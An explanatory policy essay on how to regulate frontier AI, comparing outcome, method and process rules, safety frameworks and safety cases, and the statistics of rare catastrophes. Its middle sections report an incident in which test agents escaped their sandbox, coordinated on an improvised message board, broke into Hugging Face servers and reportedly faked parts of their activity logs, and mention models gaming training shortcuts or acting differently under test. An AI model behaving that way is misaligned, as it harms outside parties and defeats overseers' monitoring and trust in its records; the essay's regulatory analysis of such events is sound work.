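# Rare catastrophes and regulator knowledge gaps as reasons for process-based AI rules

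## What a safety rule can require: results, methods or management

Safety regulation uses legally binding rules to make firms reduce the harm they would otherwise cause to other people. Food plants, chemical works, airlines and nuclear reactors all operate under it. In the 2020s governments began to extend it to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Much of that effort concerns catastrophes, which are very large harms such as mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

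A government that wants to make a dangerous activity safer can require a result, a method, or a way of managing the risk. Many regulators and scholars favour the last of these for frontier AI because, they argue, nobody outside the firms (and perhaps nobody inside them) can yet specify what a safe system is. Judging that argument requires knowing what the alternatives are and when each of them works.

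### Three kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work that they target. A firm plans, then acts, and its actions produce outputs, which include the goods it sells and side effects such as pollution or injuries. The goal of every safety rule is to change the side effects, but a rule can target any of these stages.

An outcome rule applies to the outputs, setting a result to achieve or avoid and leaving the method to the firm. For example, a regulator may cap workers' exposure to a chemical without telling employers how to stay under the cap. Lawyers usually call this performance-based regulation. A method rule applies to the acting stage and requires a particular design, technique or safeguard. This is commonly called prescriptive regulation. A process rule applies to the planning stage and requires a firm to identify,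 plan for, control and document its own risks. Coglianese and Lazer called this management-based regulation, and the name is still used.

US food safety rules for meat and poultry plants are an example of process rules, the least familiar of the three types. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which does little to catch microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require plants to list the hazards at each stage of processing, find the points where they could control those hazards, set a limit for each point, monitor it, keep records and correct any breach. Each plant chooses its own limits and does not need approval for its plan before it starts work, but inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

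Now take an AI hazard. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, give as one example of a dangerous capability a model that allows a non-expert to design and make a biological weapon. A legislature could address it in any of these ways:

- Outcome rule: a developer may not release a model that materially improves a non-expert's chance of making a biological weapon.
- Method rule: before release, a developer must remove listed categories of biological data from the training set and run an approved filter over the model's answers.
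- Process rule: a developer must assess whether its model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, decide in writing how much help would be unacceptable, adopt safeguards that keep the model below that level, and keep records for inspection.

Each draft gives the inspector a different job. Under the outcome rule, someone has to measure how much the model helps, either by running trials with real novices or by relying on a proxy test. The method rule is much easier to check because the inspector can examine the data and the filter, but a developer could comply fully and still release a dangerous model if the rule listed the wrong data. Under the process rule, the inspector reviews a file of documents and has to judge whether the developer picked the right level. The legislature has delegated that choice to the firm, which is better informed but may have different interests.

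Coglianese and Lazer classify duties to disclose information by their purpose, so these duties have no fixed place in this scheme. If test results are published to inform the public, disclosure is itself the goal, and the regulator still has to choose how to secure it. If they are published to make managers notice a danger they had ignored, the duty to disclose is a basic process rule.

### When a process rule is the right choice

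Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice among the three kinds of rule matters only because regulation is expensive. If a government could research, write, monitor and enforce rules at no cost, any of the three would work. Officials could write an endlessly detailed method rule and revise it whenever technology changed, or they could set an exact price on every harmful output. Coglianese and Lazer also assume that a firm can usually find out more cheaply than a government how to reach a given social goal. But the firm has no motive to bear the cost of reaching that goal or to reveal what it knows.

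Their answer depends on two conditions. The first is how much it costs government to measure the outputs it cares about, or something closely correlated with them. Where measurement is cheap, an outcome rule is workable and will generally achieve the goal at lower cost than a method rule, since each firm can look for its own cheapest solution. The second is how much the regulated firms differ from one another and change over time. Where most firms run similar operations with stable technology, officials can find one good technique and require it of everyone. Where results are costly to measure and firms differ widely or change fast, outcome rules are impractical, method rules fit badly, and the theoretical case for process rules is strongest.

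The words "or something closely correlated with them" matter for AI. A regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without a detector on every chimney. An outcome rule for AI would be practical if some test of a model, or some fact about its training, predicted harm as reliably. The best-known candidate is the amount of computation used in training. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, treat it as a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk, so they use it only as a first filter to identify which developers must assess their models in depth.

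In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum treat AI as the hard case because its designs and uses vary widely and keep changing. For frontier AI, this argument rests mostly on how designs and uses change rather than on their variety, since only a few firms build such systems.

Coglianese and Lazer warn that the benefits of a process rule are "just potential" until the regulator finds a way to make firms include the public's goals in their planning and then carry out the plans. Later advocates sometimes omit this caveat. Without such pressure, firms will probably not carry out their plans when doing so is costly, so much depends on how the rule is designed. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to write plans for using less of them and to have a state-authorised planner certify each plan, but firms do not have to follow the plans, and the public cannot see them.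 The federal meat rules are tougher because they combine a process rule with an outcome rule, under which a plant that ships contaminated food is in violation however good its paperwork.

### Means and ends, micro and macro

The three-way division does not distinguish "do not emit more than this much sulfur dioxide" from "do not cause an accident." Both are outcome rules, but they work very differently. In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, published a finer scheme. Its *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts rules along two dimensions. A rule can require a means (an action) or an end (a result), and it can apply to one contributor to a problem (the micro level) or to the problem as a whole (the macro level).

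American car regulation has both levels. To reduce deaths in crashes, the federal road safety agency issues hundreds of separate standards for lights, brakes, stability and the protection of occupants, each aimed at one cause. To reduce fuel use, the same agency sets an average that a maker's whole fleet must reach, and leaves weight, engine size and shape to the maker. Crossing the two dimensions gives four types, which the committee illustrates with commands like these:

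| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Install a particular type of valve; inspect equipment at set intervals | Limit sulfur dioxide emissions; pass a test for shock resistance |
| **Macro** | Analyse threats and risks; set up and carry out a safety management programme | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards; avoid a transport accident |

Method rules are micro-means rules, and process rules are macro-means rules. Outcome rules can be either micro-ends or macro-ends. For the biological weapon example, a micro-ends rule would forbid release of any model that scores above a set mark on a specified test. A macro-ends rule would make the developer pay if its model contributed to an attack. The micro-ends rule is only as good as its test. The macro-ends rule needs no test, but it relies on penalties after the harm, which the committee says can be too weak: a firm may not believe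 the event will happen, bankruptcy and insurance limit what it stands to lose, and the profit from misconduct may exceed the penalty. The committee adds that such penalties may be unacceptable as the only control where the harm could be catastrophic.

Some common labels do not match the grid neatly. "Performance-based" usually refers to micro-ends rules, but some professionals also apply it to process rules, presumably because both leave firms room to choose. A process rule does not require any particular level of performance, and is if anything prescriptive, because it sets out how managers must manage. A proposal for "performance-based" AI regulation may therefore not require anyone to measure the model's performance. "Guardrails", a popular term in AI policy, is just as loose, though Coglianese and Crum use it specifically for the two micro cells.

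Few regulators use only one type of rule. According to the National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, those that require management systems tend to keep micro-level rules for particular sources of danger as well. The committee found that claims about the merits of each type are too often anecdotal, and that systematic research on which type works for which problem is lacking. Interest in process rules was growing despite this gap, and that interest prompted the committee's report, as The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) explains.

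### Principles and rules

Regulators must separately decide how precise a command should be. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is more precise than a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Schuett and colleagues call precise commands rules and general ones principles, and treat the two as ends of a spectrum. A legislature might set a principle that frontier AI systems be "safe and secure", or a rule that developers fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

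The trade-offs between precise rules and broad principles are familiar from other fields. Precise rules give firms certainty and are cheap to enforce, but officials must know what good conduct is to write them, and they go out of date quickly. Principles last longer and can cover cases nobody foresaw, but they cost more to enforce because someone has to judge each case. They also shift part of the responsibility for working out what good conduct is onto firms. Firms can abuse either kind, by following a rule's wording while ignoring its purpose or by interpreting a principle to suit themselves.

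Process rules should be distinguished from principles, because a process duty can be as exact as a speed limit. Schuett and colleagues list management-based regulation among the other names for principle-based regulation, though they note that some scholars see real differences. US workplace regulation of hazardous chemicals imposes precise management duties, requiring firms to certify their operating procedures every year and audit compliance every three years. Outcome rules can likewise be vague ("safe") or exact (a stated yearly probability of a stated number of deaths). Uncertainty about AI hazards therefore doesn't mean that every duty on developers must be loosely worded. Schuett and colleagues would keep duties to test models for dangerous capabilities abstract for now, place security requirements between abstract and specific, and make reporting duties quite specific, since governments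 already know what they want to ask and firms have reasons to withhold information.

### Safety frameworks and safety cases

Two documents recur in proposals for process rules on AI. The first is the safety framework, a developer's written, company-wide policy for assessing its models and responding when they reach set levels of danger. It typically names some dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, explains how the developer will test for them and lists the safeguards that will apply above the threshold. Developers began publishing these policies voluntarily in 2023, and at least twelve companies had one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI.

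The frameworks differ and change often. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, notes that the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use, while others concentrate on catastrophe. METR's *Published company policies* records that the developer Anthropic's policy went from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026. A statute could hardly have kept up, which favours leaving the detail to firms. But a firm that can rewrite its policy several times a year is not much constrained by it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found the commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that matched the best practice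 of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a stated setting. The practice developed in industries such as energy and petrochemicals after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when critics complained that firms followed design rules without thinking through whether their systems were safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all this holds.

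Their sketch for an AI model shows how the parts fit together. The objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if someone tried to make it, and the authors break this down into a list of capabilities that the model must not have. The evidence is test results and reports from outside testers. The scope allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt and equip the model. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

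A safety case must do more than show that the developer followed its own framework. It must also justify the framework by explaining why a model below the chosen thresholds is safe enough to release, and the reader should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. Safety cases therefore don't fit neatly into the grid. The National Academies list safety-case regulation under macro-means because the law requires developers to make an argument, while Buhl and colleagues stress that the argument must be about outcomes and that a record of good procedure is not enough. Both descriptions are right, and which matters more depends on the regulator. The requirement is close to an outcome rule when the regulator can reject a weak case and stop a release, but it is only a paperwork requirement when the regulator just files the document.

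### The argument for process rules

With these terms in hand, the case for process rules on frontier AI runs as follows.

1. The hazards of frontier AI are poorly understood.
2. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to learn from observing them.
3. Most of the relevant expertise and information sits inside the firms.
4. Government therefore cannot write or enforce good outcome rules or method rules, and should regulate how firms manage risk.
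5. Firms will use the discretion this gives them well enough, or someone can check that they do.

Anderljung and colleagues gave an early statement of premise 1, writing that dangerous capabilities can arise in a new model without warning and can escape the developer's notice. Testing has not solved this problem. According to CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that evaluations before release do not always predict how a system behaves in the world.

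The same summary supports premise 3, noting that developers often keep control of key information. Schuett and colleagues add that the people who built a model are the best placed to test it. Testers have to draw out a model's abilities with clever prompts, extra tools and further training, and the best techniques differ from one model to the next. Premise 2, on rarity, gets less attention in writing on AI than in writing on older industries. The National Academies committee observed that in high-hazard industries it is hard to tell how any regulation has affected the risk of catastrophe.

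The inference in premise 4 comes from Coglianese. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2023), he argues that a method rule would require officials to tell firms exactly how to design, train and use their algorithms, which officials will almost surely never have the capacity to do. An outcome rule needs a result that officials can define and monitor, and general words such as "fair" and "safe" do not provide one. "Exactly how safe is safe enough?" he asks. He allows an exception where AI is part of a larger system that officials can test by itself, such as a car with automatic brakes, which they can test by checking whether it stops in time. A general-purpose model has no comparable result for officials to test.

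Short versions of the argument tend to end there, but they should go on to premise 5. Premises 1 to 3 may show that the alternatives are bad, but they cannot show that process rules are good, because a rule that leaves decisions to a firm improves safety only as much as the firm's own actions do. Premise 5 has to fill that gap, which Coglianese and Lazer's earlier caveat also identified in a different form. Coglianese warns that duties to assess and audit AI can become "rote paperwork exercises" unless regulators learn to judge the quality of a firm's management.

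Schuett and colleagues are unusually explicit about what they take for granted. Their advice is to start with high-level principles, supervise closely how developers apply them, build up expertise in government urgently, and move towards specific rules over time. They rest it on seven assumptions:

- (A) The risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and evolve rapidly.
- (B) Many safety practices are still in their infancy.
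- (C) Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- (D) Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- (E) Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- (F) Regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at setting detailed rules.
- (G) Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

Most of these restate or support premises 1, 3 and 4. None concerns the rarity of catastrophes. This omission matters because rarity affects checking firms' practices as much as writing rules.

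Because of assumption D, this argument does not support self-regulation, which Schuett and colleagues reject outright. They argue that market pressure will push developers to spend too little on safety, that the harm could exceed what a developer can pay for, and that democratic governments should have a say over such a consequential technology. They propose heavy supervision. Developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a new system, outside auditors would test models and verify companies' claims, and some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices, with power to correct bad practice. They admit that D does not clearly favour either style of regulation, because misaligned incentives are a reason not to let firms interpret broad principles but also a reason to expect firms to game precise rules.

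Assumption F is the most doubtful. It has to hold together with E, so officials who know too little to write the rules must still know enough to tell a good safety case from a bad one. This is possible in principle, as an editor can spot a weak chapter without being able to write a strong one, and Schuett and colleagues would let regulators call in independent experts. But they assert without demonstrating that judging a safety case is significantly easier than specifying the rules. Buhl and colleagues, who include three of the same authors, report a long-standing criticism that safety cases give false assurance because they are very hard to review well. They also acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe they do.

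Schuett and colleagues concede that more specific rules might be better if any of the seven assumptions fails. Such rules could dictate training procedures, ban specific model capabilities, or cap the computation used in training. They point out that American nuclear regulation began similarly, with concrete rules written by the government's own experts, and became more flexible only later.

Critics of process rules agree that the hazards are poorly understood, that catastrophes are rare and that most of the experts work for the firms. They conclude that the public should not rely on a firm's own judgement of its risks. They want fixed limits, or red lines, that are set from outside the firm and that it may not cross, whatever the result of its own risk assessment.

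## Hazards that neither regulators nor firms understand well

The first premise of the case for process rules is that the hazards of frontier AI are poorly understood. Defenders of these rules sometimes mean that only regulators lack this understanding and sometimes that developers lack it too, and the two claims can appear side by side. Giving developers the job of managing the hazards makes sense if they understand them and regulators do not, but it is much less clear what this achieves if neither does.

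### Why fixed rules fit AI badly

Coglianese and Crum start from the premise that every regulation is a generalisation. Officials can set a standard design or test when products form a fairly stable class and cause a known set of problems for reasons that people understand reasonably well. They argue that AI meets none of these conditions. Changing a system's architecture, its training data or the numerical target it is trained to optimise can make its results fluctuate wildly. When something goes wrong, the cause may lie in the hardware, the software, the data, the training or some mixture.

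For example, an AI system banned from using racial variables can still learn to discriminate from zip codes, which correlate with race. The ban could even make discrimination worse if it stops developers from looking for that kind of bias.

Coglianese and Crum want AI rules to work as "leashes" rather than guardrails. By a leash they mean a process rule that gives firms room to explore but protects the public only while regulators or outside auditors keep checking the firm's work. Coglianese and Crum apply this idea to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing the road at night. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was, and the human driver was allegedly watching television. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

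That is plausible, but pedestrians crossing roads in the dark are a familiar hazard. On this account, the company had tested too little for it, and a competent outsider could have pointed out the gap. We can't infer from this example how well a leash works when neither the company nor the outsider knows of the hazard.

Coglianese and Crum concede that leashes and guardrails can coexist, and that a regulator can prescribe the right response to a problem where it is obvious. For instance, a rule might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks for instructions for self-harm. They would keep the management duty for everything else. Their case against fixed rules therefore covers only the hazards that nobody can yet specify. A legislature that could specify one catastrophic hazard precisely could write a fixed rule for it without contradicting them.

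### When safety cases beat specific rules

Buhl and colleagues argue more explicitly for a similar conclusion. They list conditions that make safety cases preferable to specific rules and consider whether each holds for frontier AI.

| Condition | Why it favours safety cases | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have little confidence about which precise actions reduce risk enough | Rules could lock in practices that are insufficient or unnecessary | Likely: the systems are new, fast-changing and general-purpose, and nobody understands their inner mechanisms |
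| Developers have much better information and expertise than regulators | It is more efficient for developers to identify good practices | Likely, although several governments have set up AI safety institutes |
| The activity is high-risk | A higher compliance cost is more likely to be worth imposing | Possible: experts disagree about the risks |
| The requirement covers few developers | Costs stay limited, and reviews can be prompt and thorough | Likely for now, but this may not last |
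| Those developers can absorb the costs | They can bear the expense and the legal uncertainty | Development is so expensive that the rules would probably cover only well-resourced companies |

They add that safety cases look better where rules are slow and hard to change, because outdated rules stay in force. Overall, they favour safety cases for judging whether deploying a system poses an unacceptable risk. Like Coglianese and Crum, they see a role for rules too. Regulators could write rules for better-understood risks, or turn the best practices that emerge from safety cases into rules for later systems of the same capability.

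The first two rows of the table describe different kinds of ignorance. The first row is about experts in general, including those who work for developers. If these experts have little confidence in what works, the firm and the regulator share that ignorance. The second row is about information asymmetry, where the firm knows something the regulator does not.

### What delegation gains, and what it cannot

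Suppose a new model could cause serious harm in ten ways. The developer knows of six, and the regulator knows of two of those six. If the regulator writes its own rules, it can address two hazards. If it makes the developer responsible instead, the developer can manage up to six, provided it acts on what it knows. Neither approach addresses the four hazards that both are unaware of. If the developer knew of only the same two hazards as the regulator, delegating responsibility would cover no additional hazards, and the public would give up its say over the safeguards.

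Nobody can count the hazards they haven't thought of, but there are good reasons to think that these make up a large share of the hazards from frontier AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available methods, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Since a landmark 1975 study, nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure by breaking it down into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining the results. This works if they can say in advance, at least broadly, how the system might fail. General-purpose AI in open-ended settings does not meet that requirement.

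Interactions between parameters make the problem worse. A risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most current models of AI risk assume that the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. They also point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts have not agreed on what that is. A process rule can therefore require a firm to carry out an assessment that no one yet knows how to do well.

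Buhl and colleagues accept much of this. They write that even developers lack a mechanistic understanding of their models. Developers can currently argue that a model is too weak to cause serious harm. Once models are strong enough to cause it, developers will have to show that their safeguards hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities, and Buhl and colleagues knew of no well-established way to show either. They argue that nobody should deploy such a system until someone can make an adequate case for it.

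This answer now depends on the regulator's power to reject a weak safety case, not on the firm knowing more than the regulator. When neither understands the hazard, a regulator with that power stops a release that would otherwise go ahead. The first premise therefore supports a duty to obtain approval much better than a duty merely to write an assessment.

### Making a firm look for hazards

Defenders of process rules have a good reply, which is that a developer required to look for hazards will find some it would otherwise have missed. Coglianese and Crum make this argument about ill-defined or hidden harms. A management duty can force a firm to define such harms more clearly and scan for a wide range of them, and they think it may often be the only practical option. In the made-up example, a duty to search might raise the developer's tally from six hazards to eight. An official could search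 too, but the developer has the model, its logs and the people who built it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) adds that, over time, process rules can help governments learn what better rules would be. Governments may entrench bad policies if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, is meant to ease this dilemma. It lets developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence about it, which lawmakers can use later.

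How much a search finds depends on how the firm conducts it. In a structured method described by Jackson and colleagues, assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect, rather than starting from scenarios people already discuss. For each item, they ask what harm could come from the system doing something well and from doing it badly. They also look at how the items combine, and trace paths from the system's features to possible harms and from harms back to features. This can reveal combinations nobody had considered, but only combinations of categories already in the taxonomy.

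A search also works only if the hazard leaves traces before it does its damage, and whoever sees them can recognise them and stop the work. Traces are much easier to recognise once someone else has had an incident. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing, describes an example. After OpenAI disclosed a serious incident in July 2026, its rival Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's records presumably contained the evidence before OpenAI's disclosure.

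### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The incident that prompted Anthropic's review began as a safety exercise in which OpenAI measured how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI reduced the models' usual safeguards to get an accurate measurement, and relied on isolated test environments to contain them. The models ran as agents, working through tasks in many steps without a person directing each one. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents looking for the answers to their test got around the isolation, reached the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

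The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own testing until 20 July.

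OpenAI traced the behaviour to several causes. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded unintended shortcuts. Agents that were supposed to work separately had also improvised a common message board, where they shared discoveries and took on each other's goals. Many of them already had the right answer days before the break-in but wrongly believed the grading required more, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

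People had imagined this hazard in outline. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that the job there had included studying what happens when models become able to cheat their way through the infrastructure they run on. The collaboration between agents on unrelated tasks was harder to foresee. An assessment of each agent alone would have missed it, and Jackson and colleagues describe this problem with interactions in general terms.

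OpenAI also had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, Axios reports. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders who handled that response did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant. By 8 July the agents had built a new board, and within days they were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI has since conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

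So the incident doesn't fit either kind of ignorance cleanly. Apparently nobody at OpenAI understood the whole picture, and neither did any regulator. But some employees knew parts of it that the decision-makers didn't, which is an information asymmetry inside the firm. OpenAI needed a way to get the May observations to the people in charge in July, and a lower threshold for stopping. A longer list of hypothetical hazards would not have fixed the asymmetry.

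Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's process comes from OpenAI. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on the models' behaviour, but the San Francisco news site Mission Local found that the company had limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well the company had investigated.

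### Why California's law did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy, recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
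- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens within an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The legislature had therefore anticipated something quite like the events of July 2026. But no injuries were reported, nor any losses near a billion dollars, which rules out the first three kinds.

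The fourth kind comes closer to applying. The law exempts an evaluation designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI was testing hacking skill, so the exemption is narrower than KQED suggested when it wrote that the law expressly excludes this sort of evaluation. Mission Local, citing METR's findings, reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at monitoring. Someone would still have to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk. Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", more than two weeks before METR's findings came out. The office later defended the law, saying it was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

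Ignorance only partly explains the gap. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill records an amendment that narrowed some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". A harm threshold presumably spares officials many trivial reports, but it also excludes precursors, the lesser events that could have become catastrophes if further safeguards had failed. OpenAI, which once opposed the law, has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's attorney general has sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

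Both sides can cite the incident as evidence. Advocates of process rules can say that a fixed definition less than a year old failed to cover the first big test. Critics can say that OpenAI had monitoring, a security team and staff who were free to stop the evaluation but chose to continue it.

If the law had covered unauthorised internet access that caused no harm, the observations from late May would have been due at the emergency office by mid-June, weeks before the break-in. The office might not have known what to do with them, however.

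An even simpler rule would have required OpenAI to halt a test whenever an agent reached the internet without permission. Regulators could write that rule without knowing why agents break out or what they will do next. It would cause false alarms, and it would work only if someone monitored the right boundary, but OpenAI had already chosen that boundary when it isolated the tests. Poor understanding of a hazard is therefore less of an obstacle to fixed rules than the first premise suggests, at least where the hazard has a visible symptom.

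The incident also casts doubt on the hope that process duties will supply evidence for later rules, because SB 53's reporting duty produced none here. The public learned of the break-in because the victim noticed it and OpenAI chose to explain it. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, as KQED observed, no state or federal official can say how often models have escaped at companies that did not disclose it.

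## Why rare catastrophes cannot be measured, and what follows for each kind of rule

Even if every AI company reported every escape, officials would still not know how likely a catastrophe is, because no AI system has yet caused one for them to count. The second premise of the case for process rules is that catastrophes are too rare to learn from. The arithmetic supports this premise, but that may also be a problem for advocates of process rules, because the rarity that makes some outcome rules ineffective also makes it hard to tell whether a firm's safety process works.

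### What a clean record proves

Suppose that catastrophes strike at random, at a constant average rate of r per system-year, where a system-year is one AI system operating for one year. The chance of seeing none in T system-years is then e^(−rT). That chance is 5% when rT = ln 20, or about 3, so r is about 3/T. If the true rate were higher, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would have been above 95%. After T system-years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/T per system-year, which statisticians call the rule of three.

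If ten comparable models each ran for three years without a catastrophe, the upper bound from those 30 system-years would be one catastrophe per ten system-years, which is too high to be reassuring.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a far stricter threshold of one in ten million per year, though only as an illustration. To show from the record alone that a system meets it, a developer would need 30 million system-years without such an event (3 divided by one ten-millionth). A hundred systems running side by side would take 300,000 years to reach that total.

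| True rate per system-year | Chance of a clean record over 10 system-years | Clean system-years needed to show the rate is no higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 37% | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9999% | 30 million |

A system with a yearly risk of one in 1,000 is ten thousand times as dangerous as the sketch allows, yet it would have a 99% chance of going a decade without a catastrophe. Such a decade is therefore almost no help in telling it apart from an acceptable system.

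A developer can't solve this problem by counting every running copy of a model as a separate system. A million copies running for a year would give a million copy-years and a very low bound for each copy. But the threshold applies to the whole deployment, so the developer has to multiply that bound by a million, which gives the same bound as one deployment-year of evidence.

The assumption of a constant rate is also optimistic, because developers keep changing their models and the tools attached to them. The record of last year's version may not apply to this year's.

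### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers ran into this problem in the early 1990s, when computers were taking over the controls of airliners. The most often quoted safety requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years at that rate. Each of an aircraft's many critical systems also adds its own risk.

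Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test this software, assuming it may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy that just met this standard would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

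Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the wait enough. Programmers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the repaired program for a long time. The same problem arises when an AI developer retrains a model to remove a dangerous behaviour.

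Engineers can partly avoid this limit by testing a system faster than it runs in service. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month in service, and engineers can test ten inputs a second, they could finish testing in 16 days. Testing at that rate saves no time for a flight controller that already handles ten inputs a second in service. Computers have since become much faster, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. They add that the main doubt then becomes whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are correct.

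AI developers can run millions of test conversations and count how often a model gives dangerous instructions. That is useful, but a catastrophe also requires someone who wants to follow the instructions and has the means to do so, and defences that fail to stop them. Testing the model faster adds no data on any of these. The model may also behave differently if it recognises the test, a concern experts raised at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' review.

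### What prior belief can add

People can judge a system by its record and by whatever they know about how it works and who built it. In Bayesian statistics, an observer uses that background knowledge to set a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it as evidence arrives.

Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with no prior knowledge, who treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After T hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of surviving another t hours at T/(T + t). The chance of surviving as long again is therefore 50%, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without a failure must first see a billion. Under the same prior, the 95% bound on the failure rate is 3/T, the same bound the rule of three gives.

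An informed prior helps more, but then the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. In another of their examples, the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours (about 114 years) without failure, and the evidence is a clean test of 1,000 hours (about six weeks). Under one prior that just satisfies the requirement after the test, the system already has a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before any testing, and the six weeks without failure raise that figure only to 50%.

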